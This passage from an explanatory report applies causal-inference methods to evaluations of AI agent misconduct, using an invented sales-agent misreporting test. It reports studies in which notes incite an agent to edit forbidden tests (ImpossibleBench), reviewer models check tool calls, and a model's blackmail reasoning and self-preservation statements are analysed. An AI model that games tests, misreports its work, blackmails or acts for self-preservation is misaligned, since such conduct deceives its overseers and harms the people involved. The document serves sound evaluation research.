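The paradox was one of Robins's reasons for developing other methods. Inverse probability weighting requires a model of what determines the later pressure in each run, but no model of how the agent behaves. It weights each run by one divided by the probability of the treatment the run received, given its history.

Under the hard target, a run with an honest first report had a 20% chance of low pressure, so each of the 60 such runs that met it represents five. A run that had misreported had an 80% chance, so each of those 560 represents 1.25. The weighted group therefore contains

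60 × 5 + 560 × 1.25 = 300 + 700 = 1,000 runs,

with the same mix of first reports as the full hard-target group. The number of misreports in the second quarter is 10 × 5 + 200 × 1.25 = 300, which again gives 30%. Under the easy target, every run had an 80% chance of low pressure, so all low-pressure runs have the same weight and the simple rate of 30% was already correct. (A full weight would also include the coin toss, but that doubles every weight and changes nothing within a target.)

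Richardson and Rotnitzky describe the weighted data as a pseudo-population in which the history no longer influences the later treatment. Simple comparisons within this pseudo-population have a causal meaning if the three conditions behind the g-formula hold. A simulation has an advantage over a hospital, where researchers must estimate why doctors chose each treatment. An evaluator who programmed the chances of high pressure after each kind of report can calculate the correct weights from the code.

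Weights become unstable when some treatments are rare. If honest agents had only a 1% chance of low pressure, each run that faced it would represent 100 runs, and one unusual report could change the result. Weights also multiply across periods, so a run whose treatment had a 20% chance in each of five periods would have a weight of 3,125. Analysts can reduce the variation with stabilised weights, which multiply each weight by the overall probability of the treatment. Since 62% of hard-target runs faced low pressure, the weights of 5 and 1.25 become 3.1 and 0.775. The weighted group then has 620 runs, its actual size, and the misreport rate is still 30%.

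The same idea can correct for lost data. Robins treated the loss of a participant as one more treatment, and asked what would have happened if nobody had been lost. Suppose server faults destroyed half of the second reports from runs that had been honest in the first quarter, and none of the others. Under the easy target, the surviving reports would show a 37.1% misreport rate instead of 34.0%. Giving the surviving reports from those runs a weight of 2 restores the correct figure. This works only if the recorded history explains which reports were lost. If a report is missing because head office dismissed the agent, the evaluator would also have to decide whether it is meaningful to ask what the agent would have reported.

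### Marginal structural models

A marginal structural model describes how the average potential outcome depends on the treatments. For the sales test, it could be

E[M2(z, p)] = β₀ + β₁z + β₂p + β₃zp.

Fitting this equation to the weighted runs gives β₀ = 0.30, β₂ = 0.20 and zero for the other two coefficients. The model has no term for the first report, which affects the estimates only through the weights. This is how the method avoids both confounding and collider bias.

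These models are most useful in longer tests. Ten quarters with two levels of pressure allow 1,024 sequences, so few runs will follow any particular one. An analyst might assume that misconduct depends only on the number of high-pressure quarters and use all the runs to estimate that relationship. If the order of the quarters also matters, for example because the agent reacts mainly to recent pressure, both the assumption and the estimate are wrong.

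Richardson and Rotnitzky also point out that a marginal structural model with terms only for the treatments can miss effects that depend on the history. If high pressure increased misconduct after an honest report but reduced it equally after a misreport, the two effects could cancel in the average, and the model would then show no effect. Structural nested models, another of Robins's methods, can describe such effects.

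### Doubly robust estimation

G-computation depends on a good model of the outcome, and weighting depends on a good model of the treatment. A doubly robust estimator uses both and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. It averages the predicted outcome over all runs and then adds a weighted correction for the prediction errors:

estimate = (1/n) × [Σ predicted M2 + Σ weight × (observed M2 − predicted M2)].

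For the hard target and low pressure, the first sum covers all 1,000 hard-target runs, while the second covers only the 620 that faced low pressure.

Suppose the analyst's outcome model leaves out the first report and predicts 33.9% for every run. Among low-pressure runs, those with an honest first report contain 10.3 fewer later misreports than predicted, and those that first misreported contain 10.3 more. With weights of 5 and 1.25 respectively, the correction is (−10.3 × 5 + 10.3 × 1.25)/1,000, or −3.9 points, which brings the estimate to 30%.

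If the outcome model is right but the analyst gives all low-pressure runs the same weight, the prediction errors sum to zero within each group, so the correction is zero and the estimate remains 30%. With both models wrong in these ways, the estimate is 33.9%, the same as the simple comparison of low-pressure runs. In general, the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is usually small when both are nearly right.

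This matters when analysts use machine learning for the predictions. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (Poulos, 2026) tested several estimators on simulated patients. Iterated regression with an ensemble of machine-learning methods was substantially biased under a rule that changed treatment according to the patient's condition. A doubly robust estimator with the same kind of ensemble was approximately unbiased, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. McGrath and colleagues also caution that flexible machine learning can perform worse than ordinary models when the estimator is not doubly robust.

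If the evaluator programmed the chances of later pressure and recorded the variables that determine them, the model for later pressure is correct by design, and the outcome model mainly affects precision.

### Controlled and natural direct effects

The zero from g-computation is a controlled direct effect, because the evaluator sets later pressure to the same level in every run. For a natural direct effect, each run instead has the later pressure it would have met under a reference target. Robins and Greenland introduced this effect in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect. Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate it with a programme that helps smokers quit and so reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. The natural direct effect is the reduction in heart attacks that would remain if quitting had not changed anyone's blood pressure.

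With the easy target as the reference, the total effect in the sales test divides into two parts:

- natural direct effect: E[M2(1, P2(0))] − E[M2(0, P2(0))]
- natural indirect effect: E[M2(1, P2(1))] − E[M2(1, P2(0))]

P2(0) and P2(1) are the later pressures a run would face under the easy and hard targets, respectively. The two parts add up to the total effect, so they are useful for finding what share of it passes through later pressure. In general, controlled direct effects do not divide the total effect this way.

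M2(1, P2(0)) combines a hard target with the later pressure the run would have had under an easy one, and these two situations cannot occur together. That pressure may depend on the first report the agent would have filed under the easy target, but the analyst observes each run's first report under only one target. Because U links the first report to the second, the analyst can't replace the missing report with the observed one. Even with data on every variable except U, the analyst generally can't identify the natural effects when this feedback exists.

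Judea Pearl's mediation formula estimates the natural direct effect in simpler settings, where nothing affected by the initial treatment also confounds the mediator and the outcome. Applied to the sales test despite the feedback, it averages the differences between hard- and easy-target runs at each level of pressure, using the easy target's pressure distribution:

0.8 × 3.9 + 0.2 × (−6.3) = 1.8 points.

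An analyst would wrongly conclude that half of the 3.6-point total effect bypasses later pressure. The true natural direct effect is zero, because under the rules of the invented test, the first pressure can affect the second report only through later pressure.

An evaluator can assign later pressure by lottery to avoid the impossible combination. Under the easy target, 20% of runs met high pressure. Giving every run that same 20% chance, whatever its history, would produce a misreport rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34% under either initial target. Raising the chance to 38%, the share under the hard target, would produce 37.6%. The 3.6-point difference equals the total effect in this invented example because high pressure raises the chance of misreporting by 20 points in every run. If honest agents reacted more strongly to pressure than agents that had already misreported, the lottery would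 give a different figure, because it assigns high pressure regardless of which agents would normally have met it.

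## What can be learned when later pressure follows a rule or is randomised again?

The rates that g-computation recovered, 30% under low later pressure and 50% under high, apply to a head office that exerts the same pressure whatever the agent reports. Most head offices would react to the report, so an evaluator may want to know how often an agent would misreport under a particular rule for reacting, or which rule would produce the most misreports. The evaluator can answer such questions from existing runs if later pressure varied enough by chance, and can guarantee that variation by drawing the pressure at random in every period.

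### Fixed, dynamic and random regimes

In statistics, a treatment regime is a rule that sets the treatment in each period. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) defines a dynamic regime as a list of decision rules, one per time interval, that tailor the treatment to a person's changing status. In a misconduct test, the treatment is pressure, and the rule can depend on anything recorded about the run so far.

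A fixed regime sets pressure without using that record, for instance by always applying high pressure in the second quarter. A dynamic regime uses the record, for instance by applying high pressure after an honest report and low pressure after a misreport. A random regime assigns each history a probability of high pressure. The invented simulation already follows a random regime.

The g-formula also covers dynamic rules if the analyst lets later pressure depend on whether the first report was honest. For a rule that applies high pressure only after an honest first report, it gives 0.3 × 88/240 + 0.7 × 200/560 = 36%.

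| Rule for later pressure (invented data, hard initial target) | Runs that would face high pressure | Misreports in quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 0% | 30% |
| High only after an honest report | 30% | 36% |
| High only after a misreport | 70% | 44% |
| Always high | 100% | 50% |

High pressure adds 20 points after either kind of report, so the gap between 36% and 44% does not show that pressure has a stronger effect on agents that have already lied. The third rule produces more misreports than the second only because 70% of hard-target runs misreport at first, so it puts more runs under high pressure. Under the easy target, where most first reports are honest, the two figures are swapped.

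Some of these estimates are more precise than others. Of the 1,000 hard-target runs, 800 received, by chance, the pressure that the second rule would have set, but only 200 received the pressure that the third would have set. The standard errors are therefore about 1.7 points for the second rule and 3.3 points for the third.

### Finding the rule with the least or the most misconduct

If the evaluator can also choose the initial target, the two-quarter test has eight non-random rules, few enough to compare one by one. A ten-quarter test with yes-or-no reports and two pressure levels has more than 10³⁰⁷ such rules. Backward induction makes the search manageable by finding the best choice for the last period, then for the period before it, and so on. It would take 349,525 comparisons in the ten-quarter test, one for each history. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment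 Regimes*, credit Murphy and Robins with pioneering work on such optimal rules in 2003 and 2004.

In the original sales test the answer is obvious, because low pressure is always better. The method becomes useful in a variant where an agent that has already misreported takes high pressure as a sign that head office is watching. High pressure then lowers its chance of a second misreport by 10 points instead of raising it by 20. Honest agents react as before. The evaluator wants as few second-quarter misreports as possible.

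The first step is to find the better pressure for each history:

V(z, m) = minₚ E[M2 | Z = z, M1 = m, P2 = p].

Here that means low pressure after honesty and high pressure after a misreport. The second step is to average V over the first reports that each initial target would produce, and choose the target with the lower average. The hard target's average is 0.3 × 16.7% + 0.7 × 25.7% = 23%.

| Invented variant | Hard initial target | Easy initial target |
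|---|---|---|
| Misreports in quarter 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Misreports in quarter 2, pressure always low | 30% | 30% |
| Misreports in quarter 2, best rule (high only after a misreport) | 23% | 27% |
| Misreports in quarter 2, worst rule (high only after honesty) | 36% | 44% |

How good an early choice is depends on the rule that follows it. An evaluator who judged the initial target by the first quarter alone would choose the easy one. But when the best rule follows, the hard target leads to fewer misreports in the second quarter, because pressure deters only agents that have misreported and the hard target creates more of them. The schedule with the most second-quarter misreports begins with the easy target, so a tester looking for the worst case could miss it by starting with the hard one. Comparing the two targets with later pressure held low would not help, since they tie at 30%.

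Which target is safer also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If first-quarter misreports matter as much as later ones, the easy target is clearly safer, averaging 0.57 misreports per run against 0.93. *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data* gives the version of backward induction for this case, in which the analyst adds each period's outcome to the value of the best continuation.

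Longer tests need regression models instead of a table. Q-learning models the whole expected outcome at each stage. Wang and Tom explain that in Q-learning, taking the best later choice puts a kink in the previous stage's function, which an ordinary linear regression can fit badly. A-learning models only the difference the treatment makes and the chance of receiving it. On simulated data for 500 individuals, Q-learning recommended second-stage treatment when a measurement fell below 312, and A-learning when it fell below 353. The A-learning rules were closer to the truth. A-learning also suits simulations because the evaluator knows the exact chance of treatment.

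Murphy modelled the regret, the expected loss from choosing a given treatment instead of the best one. Robins modelled the blip, the effect of a treatment compared with a reference treatment. Either can be converted into the other, but *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* shows that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's and that Murphy's estimates use the data less efficiently.

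The rule that looks worst in one batch of runs probably looks worse than it is, whichever method finds it, because the search favours rules under which the agent happened to misbehave more than usual in that batch. The evaluator should run the agent again under the chosen rule and report the misconduct rate from the new runs.

### Drawing the pressure afresh in each period

All of these estimates depend on sequential exchangeability. Two designs from medicine secure it by repeating the coin toss.

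A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) randomly assigns people to a first treatment, then randomly assigns some or all of them again, with options that may depend on how they responded. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* credits the design to Murphy, who built on work by Lavori and Dawson. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials (smarts)* describes a two-stage trial for cancer pain. The trial first randomised patients to either five sessions of training in coping skills or one. Patients whose pain score then fell by 30% counted as responders. The trial then randomised each patient between two further treatments, which depended on the first treatment and the response. Such a trial contains several dynamic regimes, because some patients will have followed each of them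 by chance.

A micro-randomised trial repeats the draw far more often. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) presented the design as a way to develop phone-based health support that reaches people at the right moment. In an example from *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support*, a trial of daily medication reminders might randomise one person more than 100 times in four months. Researchers usually measure an outcome soon after each draw. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* is a protocol for a trial that will randomly choose one of three reminders at every mealtime and check whether the person logs a meal within two hours. Because the draws continue throughout the study, the researchers can also see whether a reminder loses its effect with repetition.

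An evaluator could do the same in the sales test by tossing a fair coon after the first report to set second-quarter pressure. Of 1,000 hard-target runs, about 500 would then face high pressure and misreport 250 times, while the other 500 would face low pressure and misreport 150 times. The unadjusted difference in misreporting rates is 20 points, which is the true effect. The analyst doesn't have to adjust for the first report, because it no longer influences later pressure. Comparing the two initial targets among low-pressure runs now gives the correct effect of zero, whereas it gave a false effect of 3.9 points in the original data. Matching on the first report as well would still produce the false difference of −7.6 points.

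The design also needs fewer runs. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the difference between 30% and 50% takes about 90 runs per condition, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, compared with about 2,800 for the 3.6-point total effect of the initial target. Questions about a single history need more runs. To detect the same 20-point difference among hard-target runs that reported honestly at first, the evaluator would need about 146 such runs. Only 30% of hard-target runs report honestly, so the evaluator would have to start about 485.

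Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, point out that known treatment probabilities guarantee positivity and sequential exchangeability. They also caution that the estimated effect depends on the trial's policy for assigning treatment. It is the effect of briefly departing from that policy, averaged over the histories the policy produces, and not a comparison of constant treatment with no treatment. In a ten-quarter sales test where a fair coin toss sets the pressure each quarter, the estimated effect of high pressure in the last quarter would apply to agents that had faced high pressure in about half of the earlier quarters. Agents used to low pressure might react differently.

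Whether pressure affects some agents more than others also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In the invented data, high pressure adds 20 percentage points to the misreport rate whatever the history. Among hard-target runs, this multiplies the rate by 2.2 for those that were honest at first and by 1.6 for those that were not. An analyst using ratios could truthfully report that initially honest agents are more sensitive to pressure, while one using differences could truthfully report that all agents are equally sensitive. For this reason, Yu and Qian (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials*, recommend reporting the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio together.

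### Blip effects and policy gains in agent runs

Sawarni and colleagues brought the micro-randomised design to AI agents. They specify in advance which moments in a run are eligible for an intervention, such as whenever the agent proposes to use a tool. At each eligible moment, their software records the history and the intervention takes place with probability one half. The agent then continues until the next eligible moment or the end of the run. The evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internal state and doesn't have to save a run and continue it several times.

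Let A be 1 if the coin selects the intervention at some moment and 0 if it doesn't, let h be the history up to that moment, and let Y be the final outcome of the run. The blip effect is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | history h],

where π is the rule that governs interventions after this one. Two of the quantities that Sawarni and colleagues estimate are blips with different continuations, and the third compares whole policies.

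- **Blip with randomised continuation:** the effect of intervening now if a coin toss continues to decide every later intervention.
- **Blip with no-treatment continuation:** the effect of intervening now if nobody intervenes again.
- **Policy gain:** the difference in average outcome between following a stated rule throughout the run and never intervening.

A blip can depend on how later pressure is set. In the original sales test, the hard initial target has a blip of zero on second-quarter misreports if later pressure is always low or is set by a fair coin. The blip is 3.6 points if the simulation's own rule sets later pressure.

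Early interventions change which moments the agent reaches later, so a policy gain is not a sum of blips either. One policy that Sawarni and colleagues evaluated intervenes only if an earlier intervention has taken place. A run that starts without an intervention never receives one under this policy, so the policy gain is zero by definition, whatever the blip is at moments in such a run.

The blip with randomised continuation is the easiest to estimate, because the experiment also randomised the later interventions. Sawarni and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator with the known probability of each intervention, so poor outcome predictions could not bias it. The other two quantities are harder to estimate. A run with ten eligible moments has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing no interventions, so an analyst who kept only such runs would discard nearly all the data.

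### Structural nested mean models and g-estimation

A structural nested mean model describes the blip at each decision as a function of the history. It doesn't specify anything else about the outcome, including how often the agent would misbehave without any intervention. G-estimation, another of Robins's methods, estimates the blips by removing them from the data one decision at a time, starting with the last. The original sales data, in which the simulation set later pressure, are enough to illustrate the method.

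1. **Choose a model for the last blip.** The simplest one for the sales test assumes that high later pressure adds the same amount, ψ, to the misreport rate after every history.
2. **Find the value of ψ that removes the effect.** Subtract a trial value from the outcome of every high-pressure run. Among hard-target runs with an honest first report, the misreport rates are 36.7% under high pressure and 16.7% under low. A trial value of 10 points leaves 26.7% against 16.7%, so some effect remains. A value of 20 makes the rates equal, and it does so for the other three histories too.
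3. **Correct every run for later pressure.** The hard-target runs contain 376 second-quarter misreports, and 380 of them faced high pressure. Subtracting 0.2 for each of those leaves 300. The easy-target runs contain 340 misreports and 200 high-pressure runs, which also leaves 300.
4. **Go back one decision and compare again.** The corrected rates are 30% under both initial targets, so the blip of the hard target with low pressure afterwards is zero.

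The analyst compares runs with the same first report only in step 2, which concerns later pressure. In step 4, the analyst compares all runs by their original assignment. G-estimation therefore avoids the collider bias that distorted the matched comparison, and it needs no model of how the first report arises.

With many decisions and rich histories, Sawarni and colleagues describe each history by a list of features and assume that the blip is a weighted sum of them. They choose the weights so that

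Σ (A − e) × f(h) × [Y − A·b(h; π) − later corrections] = 0,

where the sum covers every decision in every run, f(h) is the list of features and e is the known chance of intervention, here one half. Given the history, A − e averages zero. If the brackets contain an outcome from which the model has correctly removed the effects of treatment, that outcome has no remaining link with A, and the products average zero as well. The later corrections remove the effect of each intervention that took place but that π would not have made, and add the effect of each one that π would have made but that did not happen.

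The same corrections give the average outcome under any policy:

V(π) = E[Y + Σ (π(h) − A) × b(h; π)].

In the hard-target runs of the sales test, the rule that applies high pressure only after an honest report would have put 60 more honest runs under high pressure, adding 12 misreports to the observed 376. It would also have removed high pressure from 140 runs that had misreported, preventing 28 misreports. The total would be 360 misreports in 1,000 runs, the same 36% as before. One batch of runs can therefore be used to evaluate many policies, but each policy needs its own fitted model if the blips depend on what comes later.

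### What the experiments found

The experiment closest to a misconduct test used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems in which some versions contain contradictory tests that cannot be passed without cheating. The agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, had six actions. It could submit code or stop and report that the tests were inconsistent, but its instructions prohibited it from editing the tests. After each of the first five failed submissions, the agent received a note chosen by coin toss, either a neutral one or one urging a forbidden change. The instructions stated that such notes could not override the rules. Sawarni and colleagues ran each of 103 problems six times with the original tests and six times with contradictory ones. They analysed 1,218 of the 1,236 runs, excluding 18 that had no recorded outcome.

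The outcome was a detected violation by the end of the run, meaning the agent edited a test or passed the contradictory check. The estimates below are blips with later pressure randomised again.

| Moment at which the agent received the note | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
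| Fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of tests passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the agent is easier to steer when it has few attempts left or few failing tests. The evidence about attempts is weaker than the evidence about failing tests, because the intervals for the first and last attempts overlap widely.

The estimates of 3.3 and 9.4 may also differ for two reasons other than a change in the agent's susceptibility. First, a run that drew the neutral note after its first failure could still receive up to four hostile notes later, which would narrow the gap between the two groups by the end, whereas no further notes follow the one sent after the fifth failure. Second, runs that reached a fifth failure had not solved the problem, reported the inconsistency or committed a detected violation, so they may contain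 more of the hardest problems. Each estimate is a valid effect for the runs that reached that point, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of running out of attempts. The hostile note is also closer to incitement than to pressure, because it proposes the violation directly.

The other experiments tested whether a second model should check an agent's work. In τ-bench Retail, an agent handles orders for simulated customers under a store's policies. A coin toss decided whether each proposed tool call went ahead or went first to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Review helped an agent based on GPT-5 nano both when it looked up records and when it changed them. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had an effect near zero overall, but reviewing look-ups of account details had a positive effect.

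This experiment also tested the method itself. Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomised runs of the GPT-5 nano agent to predict the gain from nine review policies, each of which reviewed only one kind of tool call. They then ran the agent 456 times under each policy. The predicted and measured gains were positive for all nine policies, and their intervals overlapped every time. For eight policies, the measured gain fell inside the predicted interval. These results are encouraging, but wide intervals overlap easily, and each policy intervened in only one kind of situation. A rule that changed pressure throughout a long run would be a harder test.

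Results from ToolSandbox, in which an agent operates a simulated phone, show the risk of looking at many groups. Reviewing calls to time and calculation tools raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8), but for one of those tools, which builds timestamps, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The analysis covered 49 groups, and the intervals are not adjusted for that number. If review had no effect in any group, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat these results as suggestions for further trials.

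The researchers acknowledge that their agents were relatively small models, tested on benchmarks that the strongest models may already have mastered. Larger models might respond less to interventions or respond in new ways. The researchers also chose the history features by hand. For ImpossibleBench, the blip model used nine inputs, including the share of tests passing and whether the feedback showed a contradiction. The intervals for no-treatment blips and policy gains are reliable only if the true effects follow the assumed form. The randomised-continuation blip can be checked against the data, but good agreement there would not prove that the model is right for other continuations.

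The intervals also treat runs on the same coding problem as independent, so they may understate the uncertainty about new problems.

### What repeated randomisation costs

When a coin toss sets the later pressure, the agent's earlier conduct no longer affects it. In the sales test, setting second-quarter pressure by a fair toss would produce a 40% misreport rate under both initial targets. The 3.6-point total effect would disappear, because it operates only through head office's reaction to the first report. An evaluator who ran only the randomised version would learn how the agent responds to pressure but not how much pressure it tends to create for itself.

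The evaluator can calculate the effect of letting pressure react to the agent's earlier choices by applying the simulation's original chances of high pressure to the rates from the randomised runs. This gives 37.6% and 34.0%, the same figures as before. The calculation assumes that the agent responds to randomly assigned pressure as it would to pressure that followed from its actions. That is plausible for a sales target, which can change for many reasons, but less plausible for the supervisor in *LH-DECEPTION*. If a coin toss made the supervisor accuse an honest agent of fabrication, the false accusation would be a different treatment from deserved criticism.

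A compromise is to let the history change the odds of later pressure without fully determining it, as the invented simulation does. The analyst then has to account for the first report again, and the estimates become less precise. With odds of 80 to 20 instead of a fair coin, measuring the 20-point effect of later pressure with the same precision would take about 50% more hard-target runs.

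## Can the evaluator restart or rewrite a run instead of modelling it?

Even when the evaluator randomises the pressure in every period, each run faces only one pressure at a time. With a software agent, unlike a patient, the evaluator can save a run partway through and continue it several times, under low pressure in some copies and high pressure in others. This is called branching, and it lets the evaluator directly observe the outcomes that g-computation would predict. The evaluator can also write the earlier part of the run by hand.

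### Branching the invented runs

In the invented sales test, the evaluator would save each run after head office books the first report but before it sets the second quarter's pressure. A later save would leave the original pressure message in the agent's context, next to a new one that contradicts it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Save everything that can affect what happens next. This includes the environment (the ledger, stock, unanswered messages and simulated date), the agent's context (all the text the model would read at its next step) and any notes it keeps in files.
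2. Restore the saved copy, set later pressure to low and let the agent finish the quarter.
3. Repeat this k times from the same copy with fresh random draws, then do the same under high pressure.
4. Find the share of continuations with a misreport at each saved point, then average those shares over all n points.

For pressure p, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [(1/k) Σⱼ M2ᵢⱼ(p)],

where M2ᵢⱼ(p) is 1 if continuation j of run i contains a second-quarter misreport and 0 otherwise. Applied to all 1,000 hard-target runs, the procedure gives these results on average:

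| Saved hard-target runs (invented data) | Number | Misreports if pressure is low | Misreports if pressure is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest at first, ordinary | 250 | 10% | 30% |
| Honest at first, prone | 50 | 50% | 70% |
| Misreported at first, ordinary | 250 | 10% | 30% |
| Misreported at first, prone | 450 | 50% | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 30% | 50% |

The evaluator can't tell ordinary runs from prone ones, but doesn't need to, because every continuation keeps the U of the saved copy it starts from. The bottom row matches the g-computation result, but branching needs no outcome model or record of what determined the original pressure. Branching the easy-target runs also gives 30% and 50%, so the initial target again has no effect when later pressure is held fixed.

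Branching also lets the evaluator apply treatments that the original runs rarely received. Only 60 of the 300 honest hard-target runs faced low pressure by chance, but the evaluator can continue all 300 under it.

### Which runs to save, and how often to continue them

The evaluator has to weight the saved points by how often each kind occurred. Suppose the evaluator saves 100 honest runs and 100 misreporting runs under each target, to study both equally well. At low pressure, the unweighted misreport rate across those points is 26.2% for the hard target and 33.8% for the easy one. The hard target again seems to reduce misreports by 7.6 points, because choosing points by their first report brings back the collider bias. Weighting honest and misreporting points 30 to 70 under the hard target and 70 to 30 under the easy one restores the rate to 30% for both.

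The evaluator also has to divide the budget between new runs and further continuations of old ones. The variance of an estimated misreport rate is

(B + W/k)/n,

where B is the variance of the misreport probability between saved points and W is the average variance of outcomes within a point. For low pressure in the invented test, B is 0.04 and W is 0.17. The table divides a budget of 1,000 simulated quarters, where a new first quarter and a continuation each cost one.

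| Saved runs (invented data) | Low-pressure continuations of each | Standard error of the low-pressure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 333 | 2 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 9 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 99 | 6.5 points |

The best number of continuations per saved point is roughly √(W/B × r), where r is the compute needed to reach a saved point divided by the compute needed for one continuation. Here that number is two. It would be six if reaching the saved point took nine times as much compute as continuing from it. An analyst who treated the 990 continuations in the last row as independent runs would report a standard error of 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the true figure.

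Estimating the difference between high and low pressure may require fewer saved points, because the evaluator can continue each one under both conditions. In the original sales test, the difference is 20 points at every saved point, so only the total number of continuations matters. In the variant where pressure deters agents that have already misreported, the effect is +20 points at some saved points and −10 at others. With ten hard-target saved points, the standard error would be at least 4.3 points, however often the evaluator continued each one.

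Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used both kinds of design to study the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For a blackmail scenario, they took 20 reasoning texts from each model and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. To test how a model screens job applicants, they generated 500 reasoning texts for each combination of résumé and candidate name, continued each text only once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. The first design measures the effect of one sentence in one text, while the second is better for learning what effect a kind of sentence usually has.

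### Shared random seeds

The evaluator can give the high- and low-pressure continuations in a pair the same random seed, so that chance affects both in the same way. In the ideal case, a single random number would decide whether the agent misreports. An ordinary run would misreport under low pressure if the number fell below 0.10 and under high pressure if it fell below 0.30. Averaged over ordinary and prone runs, this would reduce the variance of the within-pair difference from 0.38 to 0.16, so the evaluator would need fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision.

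Language models are far from this ideal because they draw a random number for every word or word fragment. Once the two continuations differ by one word, the same later numbers apply to different choices. The message that sets the pressure may make them differ from the start. Sharing a seed within each pair doesn't bias the average difference as long as every pair gets a new seed, but it may add little precision.

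Shared seeds change how many individual outcomes seem to switch. With separate seeds, 31% of pairs in the invented test would be honest under low pressure and false under high pressure, and 11% would be the reverse. With ideally shared seeds, the figures would be 20% and 0%. The net difference is 20 points either way, so only the net difference is a stable fact about how pressure affects the agent.

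### Replay experiments

Turning off random sampling removes this ambiguity, because each saved point then has, in principle, one continuation under each condition. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using the model Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. A quarter of the way through a task, they showed the agent either a current description of its surroundings or one from two actions earlier. They then split the run into two branches. One continued without intervention, and in the other the software fetched a new description of the surroundings and gave it to the agent. They checked that both branches had identical histories up to the split.

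Across 106 tasks with an outdated description, the refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The net gain was 6.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 16.0), even though 27 outcomes changed. With a current description, the refresh turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. Xiao and colleagues used paired outcomes like these to train a rule for deciding when to refresh. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the rule raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%.

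In a further test with outdated descriptions, eight of the ten runs that a full refresh rescued also succeeded when the software looked again but hid the result from the agent, so fresh information does not explain most of the rescues. Without random sampling, almost any change to the text could change what an agent does next, and some rescues and failures may reflect that sensitivity. To study an agent that will run with sampling, an evaluator needs many continuations from each point.

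Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, replayed 1,864 recorded runs from three benchmarks and branched at every step except the last. At each branch they inserted a corrective message of one of four kinds and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The messages included the agent's own reflection on its progress and an action chosen by a stronger model. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, correcting a successful run at a random step always lowered the average score. The largest drops were 0.14 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.32 for Qwen3.6-35B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

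The messages may not have caused all of that decline. Li and colleagues compared each continuation with the recorded run, and a run that had succeeded could only stay the same or get worse. They acknowledge that re-running from the same step changes some outcomes even with sampling turned off and a fixed seed. When they subtracted the change from re-running alone, their method for deciding when to intervene was the best in 10 of 12 settings, down from 11.

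The same mistake is easy to make in the sales test. Suppose that in an ordinary run the agent faced low pressure in the second quarter and reported honestly. When the evaluator continues the run from before that report under high pressure, the agent misreports 30% of the time. Compared with the original honest report, this looks like an effect of 30 percentage points. But the agent would also misreport in 10% of fresh continuations under low pressure, so the effect is 20 points. To measure it, the evaluator has to run continuations with the pressure unchanged as well.

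The step at which the evaluator branches also matters. Within a run, the best steps for intervening with one of the four kinds of message barely predicted the best steps for another, with correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19. A branch at one point in a long misconduct test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of pressure applied at another.

In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues tested whether the reasons a model writes down cause its actions. When they removed a sentence, the model often expressed the same idea later, so they resampled repeatedly until it no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. The researchers conclude that statements about self-preservation are more like justifications after the fact than causes of blackmail.

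That conclusion applies only to starting texts that had ended in blackmail. The main measure also keeps only continuations in which the removed idea never returned. This selects on something that happens after the branch, which can undo the benefit of branching.

In another experiment, the same researchers told a model that a professor favoured a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and collected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved longer and longer portions of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times from each. The share of continuations with the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. This is a further reason for caution, because a concern for self-preservation could likewise influence a whole text even if removing any one sentence about it has little effect.

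### When a restart does not restore the run

These experiments used simulated environments and models whose weights are public, which makes restarting easier. An agent that works with outside services is harder to restore. If it has emailed a real customer, restoring its mailbox does not remove the message from the customer's inbox. A search engine may return different results an hour later. If the simulation includes other agents, the evaluator also has to save their memories. Recorded replies from a service help only while the agent makes the same requests as before, and after the branch it may make new ones.

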